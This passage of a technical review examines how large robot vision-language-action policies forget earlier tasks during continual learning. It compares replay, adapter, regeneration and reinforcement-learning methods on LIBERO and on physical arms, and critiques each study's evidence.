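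Larger versions of Pi0 seem to forget less. The researchers trained five versions from scratch, and NBT fell from 0.11 for the smallest, with under 20 million weights, to −0.05 for the largest, with about 650 million. They did not report how well these versions learned their tasks, so some of the drop in NBT could reflect poorer learning. Replacing Pi0's method of generating actions with ordinary regression made little difference to success or forgetting.

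Pretraining reduced forgetting mainly when the buffer was small, and the gap between the pretrained and untrained versions grew as the buffer shrank. With ten stored steps per task on Object, all three versions forgot a great deal, but the one pretrained on robot data forgot least and could still partly perform some early tasks. One plausible reason is that a pretrained policy already treats similar scenes similarly, so correcting its behaviour on a few stored examples also corrects it in situations outside the buffer. Pretraining data that resemble the LIBERO tasks could have the same effect.

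### Relearning what seems lost

Small policies usually needed more steps to relearn a LIBERO task than to learn it the first time. But when the Pi0 and GR00T study ran the same test on Pi0's image and language layers, retraining on all the old task's demonstrations took only 6–7% of the original steps on three suites and 10.5% on Long. At 10,000 steps per task, this is roughly 600 to 1,050 steps.

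This is good evidence that Pi0 had lost less than its failures suggested. However, the retrained layers had already learned one more task from the same suite than the layers first trained on the old task, and some of the faster relearning could come from that general experience. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the neighbouring tasks but never on the one being tested, which would show how much. Recovery also used the full set of old demonstrations, and a robot that still has those could have replayed some of them while learning the new task.

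To find where the forgetting happened, the researchers combined parts of Pi0 saved at different times. They used a buffer of only ten steps per task so that there would be enough forgetting to study. Success on the old task fell further when they joined the newer image and language layers to the older action head than when they joined the older layers to the newer head. The drop was largest on Long, where the scenes vary most. On Object, where every task uses a similar movement, swapping in the newer action head did almost no harm.

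GR00T lost as much under sequential fine-tuning as Pi0 did, even though the researchers froze its image and language layers and trained only its action head. Freezing those layers therefore doesn't necessarily prevent most forgetting. The swapping experiment shows which of Pi0's parts had drifted most, but a model can still lose old tasks when only one part is trained.

### Choosing what to replay

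Chen and colleagues' method, PHASER, divides each task into phases, such as approaching a bowl and carrying it to the stove, and stores the same number of frames for every phase. The aim is to prevent phase starvation, a shortage of stored frames from brief movements.

PHASER also replays some phases more often than others. When a new task begins, it compares each stored phase with the new task's phases and calculates a priority

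$$U=S\,\big(D-\gamma(1-D)\big),$$

where $S$ measures how similar the instructions and images are, $D$ measures how different the movements are on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The chance of replaying a phase is proportional to $e^{U/0.25}$. The idea is that new training is most likely to overwrite an old skill when the scene looks the same but calls for a different movement.

Suppose the robot is learning to put a bowl on a cabinet and has stored two phases from the same kitchen, both with $S=0.9$. Turning the stove's knob is a very different movement ($D=0.8$), so its priority is 0.63. Carrying the bowl to the stove is similar ($D=0.1$), so its priority is −0.32. PHASER would replay the knob phase about 44 times as often as the carrying phase. In practice, the differences were usually smaller. In one run on Goal, the 20% of phases with the highest priorities appeared 1.6 times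 as often as under uniform replay, and the 20% with the lowest appeared 0.6 times as often.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three VLAs, giving PHASER and uniform replay amounts of storage within 10% of each other. The table shows average success across all ten tasks at the end of the sequence.

| Policy | Stored frames per task | Goal: uniform | Goal: PHASER | Long: uniform | Long: PHASER |
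|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, 7 billion weights | 110 (Goal), 180 (Long) | 77.6% | 87.8% | 54.6% | 85.8% |
| QwenGR00T, 3 billion | 1,000 | 51.6% | 78.0% | 31.4% | 48.6% |
| QwenOFT, 3 billion | 1,000 | 39.4% | 79.0% | 33.0% | 51.6% |

The contrast looks even larger in a demonstration video that follows OpenVLA through Long. After each task, the video shows one attempt at every task so far, 55 attempts in all. The policy succeeds in 20 of them with uniform replay and in all 55 with PHASER. But the researchers selected these attempts, so the counts aren't success rates. A policy that succeeded 90% of the time would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of completing all 55.

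Although PHASER finished with higher success, it showed more forgetting than uniform replay for the same policy and suite. Between learning and the end of the sequence, success on old tasks fell by 10 points under PHASER and rose by 5.6 points under uniform replay. Uniform replay finished lower because the policy had learned the tasks less well, at roughly 50% success compared with 95%. It isn't obvious why a better choice of old frames should help so much with new tasks. Results for this policy and suite were also erratic. Adding PHASER's priorities to uniform replay without the equal storage per phase lowered final success from 54.6% to 23.4%. On the two smaller models, the priorities alone gave most or all of PHASER's improvement.

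To test whether equal storage protects brief phases, Chen and colleagues removed every task's opening phase from the buffer and gave its space to the other phases. QwenGR00T's success on Long fell from 48.6% to 16%, well below uniform replay. Forgetting can't account for the whole drop, so the result is weaker support than it appears. Success on the last task in the sequence also fell, to 0%, although no later task could have overwritten it and the policy never replayed that task's stored frames.

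PHASER normally needs a person to mark the phases, which takes under five minutes per task. An automatic version looks for phase boundaries at sudden changes in the recorded actions and uses a vision-language model to check them. It worked about as well as human labels in most cases, but with OpenVLA on Goal it averaged 63.6%, 14 points below uniform replay.

### Why uniform replay looks strong in one study and weak in another

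Much of the apparent disagreement between PHASER's baseline and the Pi0 and GR00T results disappears when the buffers are the same size. The table compares uniform replay on Goal across studies. The studies calculate their scores differently, as Chen and colleagues count only the drop at the end of the sequence and Lin and colleagues report the share of success lost, but the differences of interest are much larger than those caused by the scoring.

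| Policy | Stored steps per task | Learning rate | Loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 100 | 0.000025 | 15 points |
| GR00T N1.5 | 100 | 0.0001 | 28 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 110 | 0.0005 | 22 points |
| Pi0 | 1,000 | 0.000025 | about 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 2 points |
| Cosmos Policy | about 1,300 | 0.000035 | 5% |
| QwenGR00T | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 47 points |
| QwenOFT | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 48 points |

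OpenVLA fits between Pi0 and GR00T. Only the two Qwen models do not fit the pattern, since they forgot far more with 1,000 stored steps than OpenVLA did with 110. Chen and colleagues point out that the Qwen models' action heads had little pretraining. That is a reasonable explanation, but the version of Pi0 with no pretraining forgot almost nothing on Goal with a buffer of the same size.

The learning rate could be responsible instead, because it was 20 times higher than Pi0's and higher rates move the weights further from the old solution. But OpenVLA used the same rate and forgot much less. Perhaps a high learning rate does serious damage only when the action head is still largely untrained. An experiment that varied the learning rate and the action head's prior training separately would show whether this is right.

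### Regenerating or compressing old experience

World-action models can reduce the amount of stored data because they can generate experience of old tasks. REGEN, a method by Govind and colleagues, keeps only the written instructions of earlier tasks. It gives the model an old instruction and a real image from the new task, and the model then predicts actions and future images until it estimates that the old task is complete. Training on ten generated attempts per task reduced the loss on Goal from 100% to 45%, while replaying real demonstrations reduced it to 7%.

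At the first stage on Goal, 83% of the generated attempts ended in an image of success, but only 42% succeeded when the researchers ran the predicted actions in the simulator. Starting from the wrong scene also causes problems, because the model can't move a wine bottle to the cabinet if the new task's kitchen doesn't have one. For Spatial, the researchers had to start REGEN from the old tasks' object arrangements.

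RIFAR, Lin and colleagues' method, deals with both problems. It stores the first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations per task, without the actions, and the model generates the rest. A separate network infers which actions would lead from one generated image to another and rejects attempts whose predicted actions differ from these. In a test, this filter raised the share of attempts that succeeded in the simulator from 44% to 77%.

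The policy trains for 500 steps on new demonstrations and the ten most reliable attempts from each old task. RIFAR then measures how far the policy's actions on the old tasks have changed, switches to the reliable attempts where they changed most, and trains for another 300 steps.

| Replay method | Time steps stored per task | Goal: loss | Object: loss | Spatial: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sequential fine-tuning) | 0 | 99% | 84% | 98% |
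| 3 real demonstrations | about 390 | 16% | 10% | 11% |
| 10 real demonstrations | about 1,300 | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| RIFAR | 320 | 7% | 2% | 8% |

Uniform replay with ten ordinary demonstrations per task matched or beat RIFAR on all three suites. RIFAR's advantage is that it uses less storage. The fairest comparison is with uniform replay of three demonstrations per task, which takes up slightly more space than RIFAR and left more forgetting on every suite. Most of that advantage came from the filter. Generated attempts from the same stored openings left a 44% loss on Goal without the filter or the reselection, and adding the filter alone cut the loss to 11%.

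The saving may not last over a long sequence, because the generator is the policy itself, which deteriorates as it learns. By the fourth new task on Object, four of the nine older tasks had no more than four reliable attempts each, and RIFAR filled the remaining places with copies. Both studies began with six tasks learned together and added only four, so they tested forgetting less than learning all ten one at a time would have.

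*ExpReS-VLA* (Syed, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) stores real experience in compressed form. It passes each camera image through OpenVLA's frozen image encoder and stores the resulting 1,024 numbers, which take up 4 kilobytes, 97% less than the 150 kilobytes of the uncompressed image. The method keeps 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. During training, it retrieves the attempts most similar to the current scene, trains the policy to imitate the successes, and pushes the policy's internal features away from those of the failures.

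Average success on LIBERO rose from 77.9% with ordinary OpenVLA to 88.7%, and retrieval contributed more of the gain than learning from failures. But Syed and colleagues measured only how well the policy adapted to its current tasks, and never tested it on old tasks after it had learned new ones. Their claim that the design makes forgetting "architecturally impossible" is therefore untested. It is also doubtful in principle, because although the frozen encoder can't forget how to process an image, the policy still learns by changing other weights that all its tasks share. Frozen encoders also tie the memory to one model, since a new encoder couldn't use the stored numbers.

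### Separate adapters and PackNet

When Govind and colleagues trained a single low-rank module (LoRA) on each new task in turn, Cosmos Policy lost more than 99% of its success on earlier tasks in all three suites.

Römer and colleagues get much better results from supervised training with CLARE's frozen adapters. They report that on LIBERO, CLARE outperformed even methods that store demonstrations, and did not catastrophically forget earlier tasks. They used a compact VLA, so the comparison has yet to be repeated on a model the size of Pi0, although nothing in the design depends on model size.

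CLARE adds adapters only where a new task looks unfamiliar. To measure this at each layer, it passes the new demonstrations through the autoencoders of all earlier tasks and compares their reconstruction errors $e$ with the errors that were normal for those tasks:

$$z=\text{average of }\frac{e-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of an autoencoder's error on its own task. For example, if the bowl-stacking autoencoder normally has an error of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its average error on towel folding is 0.35, then $z=3$. If $z$ exceeds a chosen threshold for every earlier task, the layer gets a new adapter. To make sure the policy can learn something, CLARE adds an adapter to the shallowest eligible layer if no layer passes the test.

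PackNet has had no convincing test at this scale. Two groups tested it on Cosmos Policy, a world-action model and not a VLA. Govind and colleagues measured a loss of at least 99.7% on old tasks, and Lin and colleagues measured a loss of between 82% and 94%. Neither group explains how it applied PackNet's masks, and wrong or missing masks are the most likely cause of the losses, as they are for the PackNet losses that Römer and colleagues measured.

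A proper test would also have to measure how much of a pretrained model's general ability survives pruning. Storage is another drawback at this scale. PackNet's masks would take up 1.5 gigabytes for a policy with three billion weights trained on ten tasks, while ten of the LoRA modules that Luo and colleagues trained for a smaller VLA take up about 260 megabytes.

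## Large pretrained policies improved by trial and error in simulation

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* found in March 2026 that Pi0 and GR00T lost most of their earlier skills when they imitated new demonstrations without replay. By contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* reported in the same month that large pretrained policies forgot almost nothing when they were fine-tuned sequentially on new tasks by trial and error. Sequential fine-tuning is usually the baseline that other methods beat, but here it matched the best of the methods designed to prevent forgetting.

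### Learning from success and failure

The main experiments use OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with seven billion weights. The researchers first fine-tune it on a few demonstrations (ten for LIBERO-Spatial). It then succeeds in 57% of attempts at the Spatial tasks it will go on to practise. Next, a single low-rank module (LoRA) with about 100 million weights learns five tasks one after another. The robot makes 10,240 attempts at each Spatial task and receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

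The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in a group of eight. If $R$ is an attempt's reward, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, the attempt's *advantage* is

$$\hat A=\frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, by maximising the average of

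$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s;T)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s;T)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the attempts. Because of the limits on $\rho$, training gains nothing by raising a good action's probability more than 28%, or lowering a bad one's more than 20%, before the robot makes new attempts.

GRPO is an on-policy method. It has no critic, so it avoids the component that probably ruined replay in Continual World.

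### Eight methods compared

The researchers ran eight methods with three random seeds each, on five tasks from each of three LIBERO suites. They held out the other five tasks in each suite to test skills the policy never practised. Expert replay adds a behaviour-cloning loss on stored demonstrations, while Dark Experience Replay trains the policy to match its earlier outputs on stored attempts. Dynamic Weight Expansion is a form of parameter isolation that gives each task its own LoRA module. Two other methods limit changes to the pretrained model. SLCA trains the image and language layers at a tenth of the action head's learning rate, and RETAIN keeps only half of the weight change after each task.

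All figures in the table are percentages. The NBT here uses only the final checkpoint, so it equals BWT with the sign reversed.

| Method | Spatial: final success | Spatial: NBT | Spatial: held-out success | Object: final success | Long: final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 56.9 | | 51.5 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| EWC | 66.1 | 0.7 | 52.6 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
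| Expert replay | 80.2 | 0.6 | 49.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 73.4 | 4.7 | 55.2 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| Dynamic Weight Expansion | 79.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| SLCA | 69.9 | −0.6 | 56.1 | 84.1 | 86.9 |
| RETAIN | 66.0 | 2.9 | 53.7 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | | 51.2 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Sequential fine-tuning caused very little forgetting, so the protections against it mostly had drawbacks. EWC raised success on Spatial by 9 points over the starting policy, compared with 24 for fine-tuning. Its success just after learning was only about 67%, so the penalty had kept the policy from learning the tasks well. The researchers tried penalty strengths within a factor of ten of published values and kept the best. A much weaker penalty would presumably have scored higher, since EWC with a strength of zero is sequential fine-tuning.

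Expert replay came within a point of fine-tuning on Spatial, too small a gap to show which is better. On Object it finished four points lower and forgot slightly more. It also needs stored demonstrations, which the robot doesn't otherwise use during practice.

Dynamic Weight Expansion can't forget, but training one of its modules can't improve another, and it runs unpractised tasks on the starting policy. This makes it a useful control for the effect of sharing one module across tasks, as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning beat it by only 0.8 to 1.6 points on the practised tasks, so sharing did no harm there and brought little benefit. The benefit was clearer on the held-out tasks, where fine-tuning improved on the starting policy by 5.6 points on Spatial, 5.8 on Object and 3.3 on Long.

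Joint training still led by nearly five points on Spatial. When the researchers doubled the practice on the weakest task, sequential fine-tuning caught up.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

To find out why fine-tuning caused so little forgetting, the researchers repeated the Spatial experiment with one part of the method changed. The last column estimates success just after learning as final success plus four fifths of the NBT, because later training can affect only four of the five tasks.

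| Version | Success before the sequence | Final success | NBT | Success just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 57% | 81.2% | 0.3 | 81% |
| Supervised learning from 432 demonstrations | 57% | 29.9% | 78.7 | 93% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 57% | 7.3% | 40.9 | 40% |
| Small policy with 12 million weights | 67% | 13.1% | 11.4 | 22% |

Only the supervised policy showed the usual pattern of forgetting. It learned each task better than the original policy did and then lost most of its earlier skills.

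The other two got worse at the tasks they were practising. The small policy began with a success rate of 67%, but averaged about 22% just after practising each task. By the time it started practising a task, its success rate on that task had already fallen by an average of 63 points. NBT does not count this loss, so the small policy's score of 11.4 greatly understates the failure.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA are all necessary. But the version without LoRA kept the original learning rate, which may have been much too high for training all the weights. The small policy also lacked OpenVLA's pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and pretraining.

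### Staying close to the old policy

Supervised learning raises the probability of a recorded action even if the policy would almost never have chosen it. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only actions that the policy has actually tried, so it tends to find a solution close to its existing behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between two distributions over actions:

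$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose the old policy $\pi_0$ grasps a cup from the left 60% of the time, from the right 10% of the time, and knocks it over the other 30%. Both grasps work for the new task, but every demonstration shows the grasp from the right. The table compares two policies. The first cuts the failures to 1% and keeps the old preference between grasps, and the second copies the demonstrations.

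| New policy $\pi$ | Left, right, knock over | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old preference | 85%, 14%, 1% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Copies the demonstrations | 1%, 98%, 1% | 2.16 | 3.25 |

Both new policies succeed 99% of the time, but the second differs much more from the old policy, whichever direction the divergence is computed in.

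In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. They trained language models on three tasks and OpenVLA on picking up a can, using many settings so that they could compare policies with equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left OpenVLA's ability to open and close drawers almost unchanged, while supervised learning reduced it. In a small image-classification experiment, the KL divergence on the new task's inputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for a measure of weight change scaled by Fisher information, which is close to what EWC penalises.

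The source of the training data seems to matter more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the image classifier on supervised labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. A model trained by supervised learning on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model forgot roughly as little as that model had. If this holds for robots, cloning a policy's own successful attempts should cause less forgetting than cloning a person's demonstrations.

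Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, their best predictor of forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* applies the name to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ and cites their finding in support. The mistake has little practical effect, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ still explained 93% of the variation in the image experiment. But it does point to a gap in the theory. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient learning, under idealised conditions, finds the successful policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ predicted forgetting best.

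The evidence linking the divergence to forgetting is weaker for larger models. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across several language models, and some models that had diverged more forgot less.

Measuring the divergence on the new task may also miss changes on the old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent and varied reasoning tasks, including navigation and medical questions, and found that standard reinforcement learning still forgot catastrophically. They prove a limit on forgetting that depends on behaviour in the old task:

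$$\big|J_{\text{old}}(\pi_0)-J_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{old}}},$$

where $J_{\text{old}}$ is the expected reward on the old task, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the number of steps and $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ per step in situations that the old policy would reach. The same argument applies to a robot's actions. For a task with 100 steps and a reward of 0 or 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percentage points would require an average divergence of no more than 0.0002 per step.

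The divergence on the new task can stand in for $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ only if the two tasks are similar enough. This condition is plausible on LIBERO-Spatial, where every task involves moving a black bowl to a plate.

### Harmless directions in a large network

*Simple Recipe Works* attributes part of the model's stability to its size. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so in a huge network an update for one task should rarely point in a direction that matters to another. But this can't explain why the small policy failed, because with 12 million weights the typical cosine is already only 0.0003. If the gradients of two tasks interfere in a network that size, their directions must be far from random.

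The researchers therefore measured the overlap with a quantity they call *Fisher energy*:

$$E_F(g)=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2},$$

where $g$ is the new task's gradient and $f_i$ is the Fisher value of weight $i$ on the pretraining tasks, divided by the largest such value in the network. For two weights with Fisher values of 1 and 0.01, a gradient of $(0.1,1)$ has an energy of 0.02, because it mostly changes the unimportant weight. A gradient of $(1,1)$ has an energy of 0.5. The average was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small policy.

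The difference fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Dividing by the largest Fisher value puts each network on its own scale, so a single extremely sensitive weight could make OpenVLA-OFT's energy look small. The measure also leaves out the size of the step. A large pretrained network is not enough by itself to prevent forgetting, because OpenVLA-OFT lost its skills when the researchers trained all its weights.

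### What LoRA changes

LoRA might protect old skills simply by limiting the number of independent directions in which each layer's weights can change. To test this, the researchers raised the rank from 32 to 512. They measured the effective rank of each layer's change, roughly the number of directions it uses, and its nuclear norm, which reflects its overall size.

| Training | Average effective rank | Spread across layers (standard deviation) | Nuclear norm | NBT |
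|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| All weights | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

The researchers point to how the changes were spread across layers, and suggest that full training overwrote knowledge by changing a few layers drastically. Low rank doesn't explain the difference, since LoRA with rank 512 used almost as many directions as full training and still forgot very little.

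A simpler explanation also fits the table. Full training changed the weights about ten times as much as LoRA did, and a change of that size could do the damage however it is spread. Repeating full training with a lower learning rate would help distinguish the two explanations.

LoRA doesn't appear to slow learning here, although it often does in supervised training. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning with a simple success signal gives the network very little to store. Each attempt provides at most one bit of information, so the 51,200 attempts on Spatial provide at most 51,200 bits to a module with about 100 million weights. A demonstration provides much more information because it specifies an action at every step.

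### Other simulators and longer sequences

Forgetting stayed low in further tests. NBT was between −0.5 and 0.6 points when each Spatial task had a different camera position, lighting level or robot position, and below 2 points with three other task orders. There was also little forgetting over a sequence of 30 tasks from the three suites.

The researchers also tried two other VLAs in different simulators. OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time, learned four tasks in ManiSkill and finished with a 71% success rate and an NBT of −1.0. Pi0 learned four kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, such as turning on a tap and closing a drawer. Its NBT was −0.1, but its success rate rose only from 19% to 30%, so it had less to forget.

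Pi0 generates actions by a gradual process similar to diffusion. The researchers found that policies like this often need tighter limits, such as a lower LoRA rank. They suspect that these flexible action heads drift more easily, but did not test this systematically.

### A collapse on the same tasks

*CRL-VLA* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtained a very different result on three of the five Spatial tasks that *Simple Recipe Works* used. It also trained OpenVLA-OFT by on-policy reinforcement learning with rank-32 LoRA, but sequential fine-tuning ended with a success rate of zero and a BWT of −0.62.

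A final average of zero means that the policy failed even the task it had just practised, which no later task could have overwritten. Training itself must have collapsed, much as it did in the experiment with the small policy. The differences that could be responsible include a LoRA learning rate five times as high and the use of proximal policy optimization (PPO) with critics that shared layers with the policy. Errors in a critic could therefore have disturbed the policy too. Whatever the cause, on-policy learning with LoRA doesn't guarantee stability.

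Zeng and colleagues' own method stores data from earlier tasks and penalises changes in the policy's actions on that data. It also freezes a copy of the old critic and penalises any change in its estimates for the stored data. This discourages updates to the shared layers that would alter those estimates while a new critic learns the current task.

| Method | Three bowl tasks: final success | BWT | Six grocery items: final success | BWT | Four grocery items: final success | BWT |
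|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.00 | −0.62 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Replay | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| CRL-VLA, critic for actions | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| CRL-VLA, critic for situations | 0.67 | −0.49 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.63 | −0.10 |

In the two grocery experiments, where the robot learned to put items in a basket in two stages, sequential fine-tuning again showed no forgetting. The version of CRL-VLA that had helped on the bowl tasks showed the most forgetting in the last experiment, so the results don't establish that either version is reliably better than sequential fine-tuning.

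### Practising on fewer attempts

*Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LifeLong-RFT, a method that needs no simulator during training. For each recorded situation, the policy generates eight short action sequences, and GRPO rewards those closest to the demonstrator's actions. The policy therefore learns from its own actions, although the situations still come from demonstrations.

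Liu, Li and colleagues trained the VLA NORA-Long on six tasks from a LIBERO suite together, then on four more one at a time. They kept five demonstrations of each old task for replay. The table compares LifeLong-RFT with supervised training of the same model.

| Suite | Supervised: success after learning | LifeLong-RFT: success after learning | Supervised: NBT | LifeLong-RFT: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
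| Object | 84.8% | 96.0% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Spatial | 82.8% | 94.0% | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Goal | 72.8% | 92.4% | 25.2 | 3.1 |
| Long | 61.0% | 74.2% | 17.3 | 12.8 |

Reinforcement learning forgot less on every suite and learned the new tasks better, so its lower forgetting can't be a result of learning less. Training included replay, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without replay.

LifeLong-RFT also trained all the model's weights, without LoRA, at a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate at which full training failed in *Simple Recipe Works*. The models and rewards also differed, but the result strengthens the suspicion that the learning rate caused much of that failure.

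Off-policy learning can require fewer attempts because it reuses each one many times. *ACCRUE* adds a small actor and critic that refine the actions proposed by a pretrained policy, and carries both networks from task to task. The critic trains only on the current task, while the actor also learns to reproduce its earlier outputs on a few stored episodes. This resembles the approach that worked in Continual World, where only the actor was cloned. On simulated assembly tasks, the method reduced NBT by up to 70% compared with the strongest off-policy alternative.

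*ResMerge* (2026) keeps the pretrained policy frozen. It uses soft actor-critic to train a low-rank correction for each new task, then merges the result. In simulation, the correction network receives exact object positions, which makes learning easier but leaves untested whether visual skills survive.

### What the simulated experiments leave out

The starting policies in *Simple Recipe Works* could already do much of what they practised, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks with initial success rates that were not close to zero or the maximum. GRPO depends on this, because when every attempt in a group fails, each gets an advantage of zero. If attempts are independent, a policy that succeeds 57% of the time produces a useful mixture of successes and failures in 99% of its groups. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of groups contain any success. The experiments therefore show that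 a policy can improve existing skills without much forgetting, but provide little evidence about learning a skill from nothing.

A high starting success rate also leaves less room for measurable forgetting. On Long, sequential fine-tuning raised success from 83% to 90%. If the policy had later lost that entire gain, NBT would still have been only about seven points. The results on Spatial and Object are stronger evidence, because the policy gained 24 and 38 points there.

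*ACCRUE* also criticises earlier protocols because they fine-tune the starting policy on the whole suite of tasks before the sequence begins. A deployed robot would not normally have demonstrations of tasks it has not yet been asked to do.

The tasks within Spatial and within Object are also very similar, so improving on one task may help maintain performance on the others. *Simple Recipe Works* did not include LIBERO-Goal, where tasks share a scene but require different actions, so conflict between them is more likely. LifeLong-RFT did well on that suite, but it replayed old demonstrations.

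A simulator also makes it easy to assign rewards and start new attempts, because it can check automatically whether the bowl is on the plate and then reset the scene. If each attempt on a physical arm took 30 seconds including the reset, 10,240 attempts would take three and a half days of continuous operation for a single task. Someone would also have to judge whether each attempt succeeded and put the bowl back afterward, or build a machine to put it back.

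## Experiments on physical robots

Trial and error is slow on real arms, so most physical experiments on forgetting use policies trained on recorded demonstrations. In the main experiment, from May 2026, Zhu and colleagues trained Pi0.5, a model with about 2.7 billion weights, on ten tasks using two six-jointed arms and four cameras. They left all the weights trainable. Operators recorded 4,000 demonstrations by moving a leader arm that the robot copied. They recorded 500 for each of the five single-arm tasks and 300 for each of the five two-arm tasks.

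The single-arm tasks, in order, were stacking bowls, hanging a cup on a rack, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The two-arm tasks were putting bread in a pot, loading cola cans into a box, placing three fruits in a basket, folding a T-shirt and packing a bag. Each task had three to six steps that earned partial credit, and the robot lost half a point for some mishaps, such as knocking over the target bowl.

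The table gives scores out of 100 at the end of the single-arm sequence.

| Training | Bowls | Cup | Button | Towel | Box | Average | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 | |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 | −81.0 |
| Replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 | +1.5 |
| Joint training | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 | |

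Sequential fine-tuning learned the tasks very well at first. Its BWT implies an average of 99 on the first four tasks just after the policy learned each one, but the average had fallen to 18 by the end. The two-arm results were similar. Sequential fine-tuning finished at 38.3 with a BWT of −68.6, replay at 97.2 with a BWT of +1.9, and joint training at 83.2.

Replay also beat the separate policies, mostly because the policy trained only on the towel task folded poorly. That policy had only 4,000 training steps on this robot, while the sequential policies had already trained for at least 12,000 steps with the same arms and cameras before starting the towel task. The improvement may therefore come from more training on the robot in general, rather than from anything specific to bowls, cups or buttons.

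### Why replay beat joint training

Replay and joint training both used 24,000 training steps on each sequence, and Zhu and colleagues attribute joint training's lower scores to conflicting gradients. In the single-arm sequence, however, the button task accounts for 13.3 of the 14.6 points separating the two methods. Without that task, replay averages 96.5 and joint training 94.9. A robot that always lined up its gripper correctly but never got within 3 cm of the button would score 33.3 on the button task.

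Too little practice can't explain this failure, because joint training spent about 4,800 steps on the button task and replay about 4,600, while the separate policy reached a perfect score in 4,000. Interference from the other tasks is a plausible cause. In the two-arm sequence, joint training trailed replay on every task, by 7 to 23 points.

Longer joint training might well close the gap. The replay policy has the same architecture and does well on all five tasks, so some setting of the weights works for all of them, and joint training had not reached it after 24,000 steps. Giving the button task more weight in training might also help. The researchers tested only one training budget and one random seed, so the button failure could be specific to that run. In the LIBERO experiments with small policies, joint training was well ahead of replay.

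### How much to keep and how often to rehearse

Zhu and colleagues then varied the buffer ratio and the replay frequency, which are both normally 0.2. The middle columns of the table below are derived from their rules for filling the buffer and lengthening training.

| Buffer ratio | Replay frequency | Episodes kept per old task, at the fifth task | Replay steps per new task | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
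| 0.002 | 0.2 | 1 | 1,000 | −8.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 | 1,000 | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 25 | 1,000 | +1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 25 | 211 | −21.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 25 | 444 | −8.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 | 4,000 | +8.68 |

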